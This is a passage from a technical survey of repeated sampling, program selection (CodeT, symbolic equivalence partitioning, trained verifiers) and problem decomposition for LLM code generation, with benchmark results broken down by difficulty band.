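### Measurements by difficulty band since 2025

*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage for 16 model configurations on 322 contest problems, which experts sorted into three difficulty bands. The problems are interactive, so the submitted program has to discover hidden information by sending a limited number of queries to a judging program. Li and colleagues sampled ten programs per problem at temperature 0.8. The table shows how coverage in each band changed between one attempt and five, with the gain in points in brackets.

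| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3% → 96.1% (15.8) | 51.2% → 71.6% (20.4) | 36.7% → 59.7% (23.0) |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.2% → 92.1% (17.9) | 53.0% → 69.0% (16.0) | 34.0% → 49.2% (15.2) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 64.5% → 81.6% (17.1) | 27.6% → 48.4% (20.8) | 10.4% → 23.9% (13.5) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.1% → 75.0% (22.9) | 19.9% → 35.5% (15.6) | 7.8% → 17.9% (10.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.8% → 59.2% (27.4) | 14.1% → 28.4% (14.3) | 2.1% → 6.0% (3.9) |
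| Qwen3-14B | 14.7% → 26.3% (11.6) | 4.0% → 10.3% (6.3) | 0% → 0% (0) |

Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model overall, gained most on hard problems. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking gained most on medium problems, and the three weakest models in the table gained most on easy ones. This roughly matches the three-band example, since a problem that is hard for people can have a middling success rate for a strong model. GPT-5.2 is an exception because it gained slightly more on easy problems than on hard ones.

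GPT-5.2's results also show how much problems within a difficulty band differ. It averaged 34.0% on hard problems, from which the formula predicts 87% coverage after five attempts, but its actual coverage was 49.2%. Gemini 3 Pro's average was less than three points higher, but its coverage after five attempts was more than ten points higher. This is probably because Gemini 3 Pro's successes were spread over more of the hard problems, while GPT-5.2 solved a smaller group more consistently.

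Some of the gains came from avoiding small mistakes. Li and colleagues note that a program can fail because it formats a query wrongly or doesn't send it promptly, even when its algorithm is right. About 20% of Claude Opus 4.5's failed programs didn't compile. Another attempt can easily avoid such mistakes, but it is less likely to produce an idea that the model almost never generates.

On the harder problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, Zheng and colleagues found that ten attempts raised the rating of o4-mini at medium reasoning effort from 1,793 to 2,334. On the Codeforces scale, this multiplies the odds of success by about 22. All the gain came from the easy and medium bands, and every version of o4-mini stayed at 0% on the hard band. Game theory, greedy algorithms and problems with many special cases were among the categories that improved most. Zheng and colleagues suggest that extra attempts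 help with such problems because solvers can often guess the answer without proving it.

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all ten attempts 60% of the time, so ten failures don't prove that it can't solve the problem. But a difficulty band with many such problems should still produce some successes, so o4-mini's 0% suggests that its success rates on most of the hard problems were very low.

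Repeated sampling can add little on older, saturated benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, the leader in Vals AI's table could gain at most 9.5 points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, has 642 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code fails only four. Some other systems have more room to improve on its hard split of 51 tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, although the benchmark's makers chose those tasks partly because models had failed them.

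Harder variants of existing problems restore some room for improvement. *BenchEvolver* (2026) used models to create harder versions of LiveCodeBench problems that models had largely mastered. Gemini 3.1 Pro's single-attempt score fell from 96.5% to 56.8% on problems from the hard band. Additional attempts could add up to 43 percentage points, but the average alone doesn't show how much of that a scaffold could gain.

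### Temperature and variety

Drawing 100 programs at temperature 0 adds little coverage over drawing one, because the programs are nearly identical. A higher temperature makes the programs more varied but often makes each one less likely to be correct. For one version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100.

In the Backspace example, a higher temperature made the model less likely to pick the correct "2", but ten attempts would almost always include it at a temperature of either 0.5 or 2. Suppose that on another problem the wrong token's score is two higher than the correct token's. The chance of picking the correct token is then 2% at temperature 0.5 and 27% at temperature 2, so the chance that at least one of ten attempts includes it is 17% at the lower temperature and 96% at the higher one. But a complete program needs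 many correct tokens, and a high temperature can cause an error in any of them, so adding randomness stops helping at some point.

Brown and colleagues used only temperature to vary their samples. A scaffold can also vary the prompt, as AlphaCode did, or have the model write several different plans before any code. Varying the prompt helps when nobody knows in advance which version will work. Suppose one prompt never leads to a correct program and another does so 40% of the time. Ten attempts with the first prompt would all fail, but five attempts with each would have a 92% chance of producing at least one correct program.

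*Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) tests four small open-weight models on mathematical and other reasoning problems. Six varied attempts without random sampling solved between 10% and 29% of the problems that six random samples had all failed to solve, depending on the model and benchmark. A single attempt that always took the most likely token solved at most 9% of these problems. Six more random samples would probably have solved some of them too, so variety may not account for the whole gain. The result does show that six failed samples are a poor test of whether a problem is too hard for the model.

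### Coverage as an upper limit

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sampled program passes the hidden tests. Chen and colleagues describe this as letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the program. A user who asks for one program has no such oracle. A selector's accuracy equals coverage only if it picks a correct program whenever one exists.

A version of Codex with additional training solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one was correct on 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues submitted only the program with the highest average log-probability per token, the pass rate was 44.5%, so this simple selector achieved only about a sixth of the possible gain.

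Published scores don't always separate single-attempt from multiple-attempt results. OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of 2,719 for o4-mini with multiple attempts and access to a command line. Zheng and colleagues measured 2,116 for o4-mini-high with one attempt and no tools. With ten attempts, they measured 2,334 for the medium-effort version, still almost 400 points below OpenAI's figure, and they suspect that tools account for most of the remaining gap.

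Selecting a correct program is also harder in the difficulty bands where making many attempts helps most. In the three-band example, ten attempts at an easy problem produce eight correct programs on average, so a random choice is right 80% of the time. On a hard problem, 100 attempts produce at least one correct program 63% of the time, but when they do, usually only one or two of the 100 are correct.

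## Choosing one program from many

The selected accuracy of a best-of-N scaffold is the pass rate of the programs that its selector picks:

selected accuracy = coverage × s

Here, s is the chance that the selector picks a correct program when at least one exists. For the Codex results on HumanEval above, s was 44.5/77.5, or 57%.

Extra attempts are worthless if the selector picks at random, because a random candidate is no likelier to be correct than a single attempt.

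### Selectors that only read the programs

The cheapest selectors never run the candidates. *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) describes a common one, Coder reranking, which picks the program that the model itself considers most probable. Each token has a probability below one, so every extra token lowers the probability of the whole program. To avoid favouring short programs, scaffolds usually average the log-probabilities over the program's L tokens:

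score = (1/L) Σ log p_i

*Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (2023) reports that one version of Codex scored 60.4% on HumanEval with this rule and 63.3% with a rule that favours programs sharing many words with the other candidates.

Choosing the program the model considers most probable works poorly on contest problems. Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, used two open-weight models to draw eight programs for each of 150 LiveCodeBench problems. On the hard problems, the most probable candidate passed 19.9% of the tests on average, compared with 22.2% for the first candidate drawn. Probability measures how typical a program is of the model's output, so programs with common mistakes can also score highly. For example, if a model tends to drop one letter instead of two in the Backspace problem, the wrong programs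 get higher scores than the correct ones.

Coder-Reviewer reranking adds a check in the opposite direction, by asking how probable the problem statement is given the program. *Explain-then-Translate* (2023) gives the formula, where x is the statement, y is the program, |x| and |y| are their lengths, and α is a weight between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − α) · log p(y | x) / |y| + α · log p(x | y) / |x|

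The "ends in t" program for Backspace is short and ordinary, so its first term may be high. But nothing in it suggests a Backspace key, so the statement is improbable given the program, which lowers the second term. The drop-one program differs from a correct one by a single number, so the second term is probably about the same for both.

A model can also act as a judge, reading all the candidates and choosing the best. In *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models judge their own programs on 438 LiveCodeBench problems. With ten candidates per problem, the judges chose a correct program 56.9% of the time on average, compared with 56.5% for a single attempt. On average, 70.4% of the problems had at least one correct candidate. A model that misread the problem statement when writing a program may well misread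 it again when judging. A stronger model might judge better, but this experiment didn't include one.

### Selectors that run the programs

After filtering on the public tests, AlphaCode ran the remaining programs on newly generated inputs, grouped those that gave identical outputs, and submitted one from each of the largest groups. This method doesn't require the correct outputs for the new inputs. Correct programs must all agree on valid inputs, whereas wrong programs can differ in many ways, so a large group is more likely to be correct. Grouping also avoids using several of the ten submissions on the same idea. Li and colleagues found that AlphaCode performed at about the level of the median competitor on Codeforces.

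CodeT, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, developed at Microsoft, has the model write the expected outputs as well as the inputs. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes N candidate programs.
2. In separate calls, the same model writes tests, each with an input and an expected output.
3. The scaffold runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
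4. Each group's score is the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass, and the scaffold submits a program from the group with the highest score.

CodeT assumes that the model's programs and tests are independent random samples, and that two wrong programs rarely pass the same tests by chance. On HumanEval, it raised a Codex model's score from 47.0% with one attempt to 65.8% when choosing from 100 programs. At least one of the 100 was correct for 92.1% of problems. AlphaCode's method, which groups programs by their outputs alone and chooses from the largest group, reached 55.1%. CodeT's score depends heavily on the quality of the tests. InCoder, a weaker model, scored 20.6% with its own tests and 26.8% with tests from the stronger Codex model.

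### When agreement favours the wrong program

Suppose six candidates for a hard problem share one misunderstanding and pass the same five generated tests, while one correct program passes nine. CodeT multiplies the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass, so the wrong group scores 6 × 5 = 30, the correct program scores 1 × 9 = 9, and CodeT submits a wrong program. The correct group would need four programs to outscore the wrong group. If the model solves the problem 1% of the time, 100 attempts produce four or more correct programs only about 2% of the time.

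Generated tests don't necessarily expose an error in the generated programs, because the same model wrote both. If the tests and programs are based on the same misreading of the problem statement, some of the tests' expected outputs will match the wrong programs' outputs.

CodeT ranked a group of incorrect programs first on a HumanEval problem about sorting a list. The direction of the sort depends on whether the sum of the first and last values is odd or even. Four programs used the sum of the whole list instead and passed 138 generated tests, for a score of 552 (4 × 138). Three correct programs passed 158 tests, for a score of 474 (3 × 158). Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, an earlier Codex model had written a correct program but CodeT ranked another group first. They attribute about a fifth of these failures to causes such as ambiguous problem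 descriptions and missing imports, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the problem.

Their results on APPS, with 50 attempts per problem, show how the selector's success depends on difficulty:

| APPS band | Single attempt | Selected by CodeT | Coverage | Chance of picking a correct program when one exists (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 27.2% | 34.6% | 59.4% | 58% |
| Interview | 5.1% | 8.1% | 23.0% | 35% |
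| Competition | 1.8% | 2.2% | 12.1% | 18% |

On the competition problems, the extra attempts raised coverage by 10.3 points but the score by only 0.4, because CodeT didn't pick most of the correct programs they produced. These results are from 2022, and CodeT had no public tests to use.

*Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation* (2023) presents SRank, a variant that also ranks groups by how much their outputs overlap, so a group can rank higher if other groups behave similarly on most inputs. SRank was about as accurate as CodeT in the comparison by Cho and colleagues.

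### Finding an input that separates two programs

Random tests often miss the one case on which two programs differ, so several newer selectors search for it. In *S\** (2025), a model looks at two candidates at a time and writes inputs meant to make them behave differently, and the scaffold runs both programs. The pair "wlclsnht" and "ct" would distinguish the correct Backspace program from the "ends in t" program, since one prints YES and the other NO. The selector still has to decide which answer is right, but one case may be easier to judge than two whole programs.

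In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate test inputs by fuzzing rather than with a model. Fuzzing is a software-testing technique that repeatedly alters inputs to reach parts of a program that earlier inputs missed. Their selector then compares how the candidate programs behave on these inputs. They report results that match or beat those of other recent methods.

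Symbolic equivalence partitioning (SEP), a method by Cho and colleagues, uses a solver instead of trial and error to find inputs on which programs differ. It first removes candidates that fail a public test. It then converts the paths through two programs into logical constraints, and the solver searches for a valid input that gives different results. Programs for which it finds no such input go into the same group, and the scaffold submits one from the largest group. Because the search has a time limit, programs in the same group may still differ on some input.

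On one LiveCodeBench problem, which asks for the largest product of any group of numbers in a list, all ten candidate programs passed the public tests. The solver found that for the list 0, 0, −1, one program returned 0 and another returned 1. SEP ended up with four groups of programs, and all seven programs in the largest group were correct.

The table shows results on LiveCodeBench with ten candidates per problem. Cho and colleagues used only problems that ask for a single function, and they don't break the results down by difficulty.

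| Model | Single attempt | Model judge | CodeT | SEP | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.7% | 11.9% | 18.0% | 25.6% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 52.1% | 55.7% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 73.3% | 72.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.0% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 85.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.6% | 84.3% | 87.8% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| Average of all seven models | 56.5% | 56.9% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.4% |

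SEP achieved 59% of the possible gain over a single attempt, and CodeT achieved 33%. SEP's lead seems to come from its public-test filter rather than its solver. Without the filter, SEP averaged 60.7%, slightly below CodeT, and the description of the CodeT runs includes no such filter. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same public tests.

Llama-3.1-8B gained most from the public-test filter. Most of its programs were wrong, but when at least one was correct, SEP picked a correct one 93% of the time. Without the filter, the accuracy of its selected programs fell from 25.6% to 17.8%. A weak model's mistakes are often crude enough for a few public tests to catch, which makes selection easier.

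### Trained verifiers

A verifier is a model trained to predict whether a program is correct. *Iterative Self-Training for Code Generation via Reinforced Re-Ranking* (2025) describes an early example, LEVER, which uses the problem text, the program and the results of running it. These results can reveal errors that are hard to spot in the code, such as a negative number where the problem asks for a count. Other verifiers, usually called reward models, score programs without execution results.

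*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write better tests. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for each test that a known correct solution passes. That alone would encourage trivial tests, so in the second stage a test must also make a particular wrong program fail. The same model also learns to write solutions during this training. To choose among candidate programs, the scaffold pools the tests written for all of them and submits the program that passes the most.

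A small DeepSeek model generated 32 candidate programs for each LiveCodeBench problem. Before training, using the model's own tests to choose among them raised the score from 28.6% to 43.0%. Using only the public tests gave 46.0%, and combining them with the generated tests added only 0.2 points. After training, the model scored 37.0% with one attempt, 48.8% with its own tests and 54.8% with both kinds of tests.

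### The limit set by imperfect tests

Now consider a scaffold that draws programs until one passes its tests and submits that one. Suppose each program is correct with probability p, correct programs always pass, and a wrong program passes with probability f. On each draw, the chance of a correct program that passes is p, and the chance of a wrong program that passes is f(1 − p). The first passing program is therefore correct with probability

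p / (p + f(1 − p))

More draws make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't change the probability that a passing program is correct, because the formula doesn't include the number of draws. With f = 0.05, that probability is 0.99 for p = 0.8, 0.83 for p = 0.2 and 0.17 for p = 0.01. The next table applies the formula to the medium and hard bands of the earlier three-band example, counting a problem as failed if no program passes.

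| Maximum attempts | Medium: coverage | Medium: selected | Hard: coverage | Hard: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 89% | 78% | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 100% | 83% | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 17% |

In the hard band, where each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct (p = 0.01), raising the limit from 100 attempts to 1,000 raises coverage by 37 points but doesn't improve the score. Better tests would help much more. For 90% of passing programs to be correct, the share of incorrect programs that pass the tests (f) would have to fall to about 0.1%.

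Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on HumanEval and MBPP in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used each benchmark's original tests to accept or reject programs, then checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. For most models, they sampled 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Some weak models' accepted programs were correct less often than a single program from GPT-4o, so under this rule they couldn't match GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The wrong programs typically contained logical errors, mishandled special cases such as an empty list, or ran too slowly on large inputs.

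The share of accepted programs that are wrong also rises with the number of attempts allowed. Easy problems get an accepted program early, so later attempts go to the hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. In a benchmark with equal numbers of problems in the three bands and f = 0.05, 9% of accepted programs are wrong with one attempt and 34% with 100.

To estimate the value to users, Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program, nothing if no program passed, and a penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they tested, even if computation cost nothing. This limit doesn't apply to benchmark scores, because a benchmark scores a wrong program the same as a missing one. Trying again after every rejection therefore can't lower the expected score.

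### Can a weaker model catch up?

The conclusion that weaker models can't always catch up follows from the formula, but it depends on the quality of the tests, and most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. Stroebl and colleagues used human-written tests and didn't study model-generated ones, which can also reject correct programs. They note that HumanEval and MBPP tasks are often ambiguous about special cases, so some programs they counted as wrong may follow a reasonable reading of the task.

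The limit also applies only to scaffolds that submit the first passing program. Suppose a scaffold draws 10,000 programs at p = 0.01 and f = 0.05. About 100 correct programs and 495 wrong ones will pass. If the scaffold then groups the passing programs by behaviour, the correct ones form the largest group unless more than about a fifth of the wrong ones share the same mistake. A selector that compares passing programs can therefore do much better than 17%, provided the model's mistakes vary.

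In later results, the weaker model sometimes caught up with the stronger one. Xu and colleagues tested two DeepSeek models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. On LiveCodeBench, the smaller model scored 14.4% with one attempt and 30.1% with 32 attempts and both public and generated tests to choose among them, slightly more than the larger model's 28.6% with one attempt. With generated tests alone, the smaller model reached 22.0%.

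In Cho and colleagues' experiments, Phi-4-mini scored 65.6% with one attempt on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with extra tests. With 20 candidates, its coverage was 87.2%, and selecting with SEP gave 80.5% accuracy. The SEP result beat Qwen3-4B's single attempt (75.0%) but not Qwen3-14B's (84.4%), though a perfect selector would have beaten both. On LiveCodeBench, Phi-4-mini's 20 attempts included a correct program for only 34.2% of problems, so no selector could have raised its score to the 82.9% that Qwen3-14B achieved with one attempt.

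### Recent results by difficulty band

Ramesh and Huang report results by difficulty for their 150 LiveCodeBench problems. Their selector removes programs that don't run, then scores the rest on public tests, code structure and a judge's opinion. Using the selected program instead of the first candidate raised the average share of tests passed from 0.83 to 0.92 on easy problems, from 0.44 to 0.71 on medium ones and from 0.22 to 0.42 on hard ones. As a share of the tests that the first candidate failed, the gain was about half on easy and medium problems and a quarter on hard ones.

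These figures measure the share of tests passed, not the share of problems solved. A program that passes 11 of 12 tests counts as 0.92 here but fails the problem under the usual rule, so the gain in solved problems could be smaller or larger. The scoring tests also include public tests, some of which may have been used to choose the program. Ramesh and Huang don't report coverage, so it is unclear how much of the remaining shortfall on hard problems a better selector could recover. Choosing by public tests alone did slightly better than the full method in every band, scoring 0.44 on the hard problems, so adding the judge and the other measures seems to have made selection slightly worse.

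The pass rates come from TACO, a benchmark with five difficulty levels. Xu and colleagues drew 16 candidates per problem from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and chose among them with the model's own tests, both before and after they trained it. They used no public tests.

| TACO level | Untrained: single attempt | Untrained: selected | Trained: single attempt | Trained: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
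| Easy | 34.9% | 43.7% | 46.1% | 58.9% |
| Medium | 24.8% | 32.3% | 37.5% | 50.6% |
| Medium-hard | 13.1% | 17.2% | 24.4% | 34.4% |
| Hard | 2.8% | 4.0% | 10.6% | 25.3% |
| Very hard | 0.7% | 1.5% | 6.7% | 12.8% |

For the untrained model, selection added 9 points on easy problems and 1 point on hard ones, although it multiplied the odds of success by about 1.5 on both. For the trained model, it added 13 points on easy problems and 15 on hard ones. Hard problems can therefore benefit as much as easy ones if the model solves them often enough and writes good tests. The training problems also came from TACO, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of problem.

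### When more candidates lower the score

Coverage can't fall as a scaffold adds candidates, but selected accuracy can. Suppose a reward model gives every correct program a score of 0.8, gives 5% of wrong programs a higher score, and gives the rest a lower one. The scaffold submits the program with the highest score. It succeeds if the pool contains a correct program and no wrong one that scores higher. For a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, the chance of success with N candidates is

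0.96^N − 0.76^N

When the scaffold submits the highest-scoring program, the chance that it is correct rises from 20% with one candidate to 61% with eight, then falls to 44% with 20 and 2% with 100. This is because some wrong program nearly always has the highest score in a large pool. If the scaffold instead submitted the first program to score at least 0.8, that program would be correct 83% of the time, and extra candidates would not lower that rate.

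On LiveCodeBench without public tests, Xu and colleagues found that selection with a reward model or with tests from an untrained generator could become less accurate as they added candidates, while selection with tests from their trained generator kept improving. All the methods improved when they first filtered candidates with public tests. On TACO, choosing among 16 candidates with tests from a separate model, CodeRM-8B, gave a score of 23.7%, slightly below the 24.1% for a single attempt.

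Some results in Cho and colleagues also decline with more candidates. When GPT-OSS-20B judged its own programs on LiveCodeBench, its score fell from 84.3% with 10 candidates to 81.7% with 20, even though coverage rose from 96.6% to 98.2%. The drop is about 11 of 438 problems, which could be chance.

Adding tests is more reliable than adding candidates, but only if the tests are good enough. Xu and colleagues prove a bound for scaffolds that submit the program passing the most generated tests. Let α be the chance that a test's expected output is wrong, and δ the chance that a test is right and makes a given wrong program fail, taking the wrong program that is hardest to catch. If δ is greater than α, the tests are independent, and at least one of N candidates is correct, then with K tests the chance of picking a wrong program is at most

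(N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

With 16 candidates, guaranteeing an error rate below 5% takes about 285 tests if δ and α differ by 0.2, and about 1,140 if they differ by 0.1. These are worst-case figures, and fewer tests often work well in practice. In the paper's experiments on TACO, increasing the tests per candidate from one to four raised the trained model's selected accuracy from 35.4% to 36.4%.

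If δ is no greater than α, the bound guarantees nothing, however many tests the model writes. This is most likely on hard problems, where the model's tests miss subtle mistakes and contain more wrong expected outputs if it misunderstands the problem statement.

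## Splitting a problem into parts

Decomposition splits a problem into parts, solves each part in a separate call and joins the results. A best-of-N scaffold instead samples whole programs, so a single mistake makes a candidate useless even if the rest is correct. With decomposition, the scaffold can combine a correct first part from one call with a correct second part from another, even if no single call gets the whole program right.

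### What counts as decomposition

Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026), in *DecompRL*, define decomposition by what the model can see while it writes. In a single call, the model follows a plan D, writes the parts I_1 to I_n in order, and sees all the earlier parts as it writes the next one:

P(I_1, …, I_n | D) = Π P(I_i | D, I_1, …, I_(i−1))

With decomposition, it sees only the plan:

P(I_1, …, I_n | D) = Π P(I_i | D)

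The plan therefore has to specify everything about each part that the others depend on, such as which values a function receives and returns. In exchange, the scaffold can swap one version of a part for another.

Researchers also use "decomposition" for scaffolds that keep the program in one piece. *SEMAG* splits the work into stages. It starts with a single model call. If the program fails the public tests, the scaffold adds a planning step, then repairs based on a trace of the program's variables, and finally proposals from several model calls that debate the problem. Every stage works on a whole program, so this is planning and repair rather than decomposition.

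*Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2025) presents PlanSearch, which searches over plans. It asks the model for about three to six observations about the problem, such as "use binary search", and forms every combination of up to two. The model derives further observations from each combination and turns them into a prose strategy, then pseudocode, then a Python program. It also writes a second strategy, assuming the first is wrong. On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coverage was 77.0% with PlanSearch and 55.6% with repeated sampling. Each method generated 200 programs per problem, but PlanSearch also had to generate the observations and strategies.

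*DISC* (Light, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) splits up a solution instead of a problem. It samples several complete solutions, keeps the best and cuts its text in two. It then samples new continuations to estimate which piece the model is more likely to get wrong, draws more samples there and cuts again. Each continuation depends on the text before it, so DISC can't swap pieces between solutions. It raised a Llama model's pass rate on APPS from 1% to 5.5%, but most experiments used the benchmark's own tests to guide the search, which a scaffold couldn't do in practice.

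### A full pipeline

Parsel, which Zelikman, Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, set the pattern that DecompRL follows:

1. The scaffold sends the model the problem statement and asks for a list of Python functions with empty bodies. Each function has a signature, which gives its name and the types of its inputs and output, and a short description of what it does.
2. For each function, the scaffold makes several separate calls. Each call contains the problem statement, the whole list and the name of the function to write, and tells the model to assume that the other functions work.
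3. The scaffold joins one version of each function into a program, and repeats this for many combinations.
4. It runs the resulting programs on tests.

Splitting a program into n functions and generating k versions of each takes nk + 1 calls and produces up to k^n programs. DecompRL uses up to six functions and eight versions of each, so 49 calls can produce up to 262,144 programs. In its evaluations, it runs at most 4,096 of them per split.

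One LiveCodeBench problem in Decugis and colleagues gives a number n and asks for the smallest number, at least as large as n, whose binary form contains only ones. For n = 5, the answer is 7, or 111 in binary. The problem needs only one line of Python, but a model trained with DecompRL split it into six functions. The main functions find a power of two and subtract 1 from it. Another counts the ones in a binary number but has no role in the final calculation, and another is a placeholder.

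The plan also describes the first function incorrectly, as finding the smallest power of two greater than or equal to n. For n = 4 that is 4, and subtracting one gives 3, but the right answer is 7. The split still led to correct programs, presumably because some of the implementing calls, which were also given the problem statement, did not follow the description.

Two other early systems reuse parts differently. CodeChain (Le, Chen and colleagues, 2023) groups similar functions from a first round of programs, picks a representative of each group and includes these when asking the model for revised programs. FunCoder (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) splits functions into a tree of smaller ones and picks the version of each function that agrees most with the others.

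Parsel, CodeChain and FunCoder use existing models without further training. DecompRL trains the model to split problems through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. One copy of the model writes the splits and another writes the functions. Training updates one copy at a time, because updating both together made the outputs too uniform. The credit for a split or function depends on how much worse the results would be without the programs that contain it. The training objective also favours splits that produce at least a few correct programs over those with a good average, because the aim is coverage.

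### Three parts, four versions

Suppose a program has three parts of equal length, and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. A single call produces a correct program with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. Sampling four whole programs raises coverage, the chance that at least one is correct, to 1 − 0.875⁴, or 41%.

If the scaffold instead draws four versions of each part, it generates about the same amount of text. Each part has at least one correct version with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, and all three do with probability 0.94³, or 82%. In general, if part i succeeds with probability q_i, k versions of each part give

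coverage = Π (1 − (1 − q_i)^k)

| Versions of each part, or whole programs | Coverage from whole programs | Coverage from parts | Programs to run when combining parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% | 1 |
| 2 | 23% | 42% | 8 |
| 4 | 41% | 82% | 64 |
| 8 | 66% | 99% | 512 |

The 64 programs made from four versions of each part have the same coverage as about 13 independent programs, while 64 independent programs would have a coverage of 99.98%. Coverage is lower because the combinations share parts, so if all four versions of one part are wrong, every combination fails. Producing all the parts takes roughly as much generation as four complete programs.

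Decomposition saves generation but adds execution, because the scaffold has to run up to 64 programs instead of four. Decugis and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, to compare generating 512 whole programs for one problem with recombining parts into 512 programs. The whole programs took about 198,000 tokens and 2,100 seconds to generate, while the parts took about 4,000 tokens and 42 seconds. Running the candidates took 11,878 seconds either way, so decomposition cut total time by only 15%. When the work was spread over parallel machines, decomposition was 3.6 times as fast with few graphics chips generating text, but only 1.3 times as fast with many. Its financial advantage therefore depends on the cost of running programs.

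### What the arithmetic assumes

The 82% figure depends on a correct split, parts that fit together, errors that are independent, and a test that finds the right combination.

It also assumes that the difficulty is spread across the parts. In Backspace, reading the input and printing the answers is trivial, and nearly all the difficulty is in the function that answers YES or NO for one pair. If that function is right 12.5% of the time and the other parts always are, four versions of each part give a 41% chance that some combination is correct, the same as four whole programs. If two of the three parts are right 90% of the time and the third only 15%, the chance with decomposition is about 48%.

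Errors are correlated if every call receives the same misleading description. In the binary problem above, the plan got the phrase "greater than or equal to" wrong, so sampling more versions of the function wouldn't necessarily help. Parts can also be individually correct but not fit together. For example, one function might return positions counted from zero while another expects them to start at one.

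Decugis and colleagues checked how often a part is right or wrong regardless of the other parts it is combined with. They took 20 splits of CodeContests problems that had produced at least one correct program, and tested every combination of up to four versions of each function. In 17 of the 20 splits, every combination made only of functions that appeared in some passing program also passed. Across all 20, 34 of the 893 such combinations (4%) failed. Mismatches were therefore rare, but the sample excludes every split whose parts never worked together.

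Recombination also doesn't make selection easier. On average, one in eight of the 64 recombined programs is correct, the same share as among programs sampled whole, so the scaffold needs a good selector as much as best-of-N does.

### When the split is wrong

If the model finds a correct split with probability c, coverage from one split can't exceed c, however many versions of each part the scaffold samples. Suppose c is 90% and a single call that writes the whole program solves the problem 95% of the time. Splitting then solves it at most 90% of the time, even if every part is written correctly. A second split would raise that limit to 99%, but two attempts at the whole program would reach 99.75%.

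Splitting helps more on harder problems, provided the scaffold tries more than one split. Suppose the split in the three-part example is correct half the time, and that whole programs depend on finding the same plan. A single call then succeeds 6% of the time. One split with four versions of each part succeeds 41% of the time, compared with 23% for four whole programs. With 32 versions of each part, coverage from a single split stops at 50%, while 32 whole programs reach 87% because each tries again to find the plan. Eight different splits with four versions of each part reach 99% with the same amount of implementation text.

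Several experiments suggest that the plan often matters more than the code written from it. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write five solution sketches for each of 75 LiveCodeBench problems, then drew 25 programs from each sketch. Each sketch's success rate tended towards 0% or 100%. Most of the variation came from whether the sketch was right, and drawing more programs from a bad sketch rarely helped. In their work on DecompRL, Decugis and colleagues found that training the model to write functions added little once they had trained it to split problems.

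*Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite on mathematics problems, where using a larger model to carry out the steps helped more than using one to plan them. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the tasks and the kind of improvement differ, but they leave open which stage would limit a stronger model on code.

Splitting also gains little on easy tasks. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini scored 83.6% on HumanEval when called directly and 82.5% with a scaffold that plans a sequence of subtasks and solves each in a separate call. A version that lets subtasks run in parallel scored 84.3%, but across their benchmarks it used about four times as many tokens as methods that reason through the steps in one call. One of those single-call methods, asking the model to think step by step, scored 86.2% on HumanEval.

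### Are separate calls easier for the model?

So far, the argument for decomposition has been that it allows recombination. Wolf, Rothberg and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models*, add a different one: a model may solve a part more reliably when nothing else is in its input. They measure difficulty by the average number of attempts needed for one success, N = 1/p. If the two parts need N_1 and N_2 attempts on their own, solving both in separate calls takes N_1 × N_2 attempts when only the combined result can be tested. Under their assumptions, a single call for both parts very probably needs at least

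N ≥ N_1 · N_2 · e^(Δ(L_1 + L_2)/4)

Here L_1 and L_2 are the lengths, in tokens, of the shortest solutions, and Δ is a positive constant that depends on how much the two parts interfere with each other.

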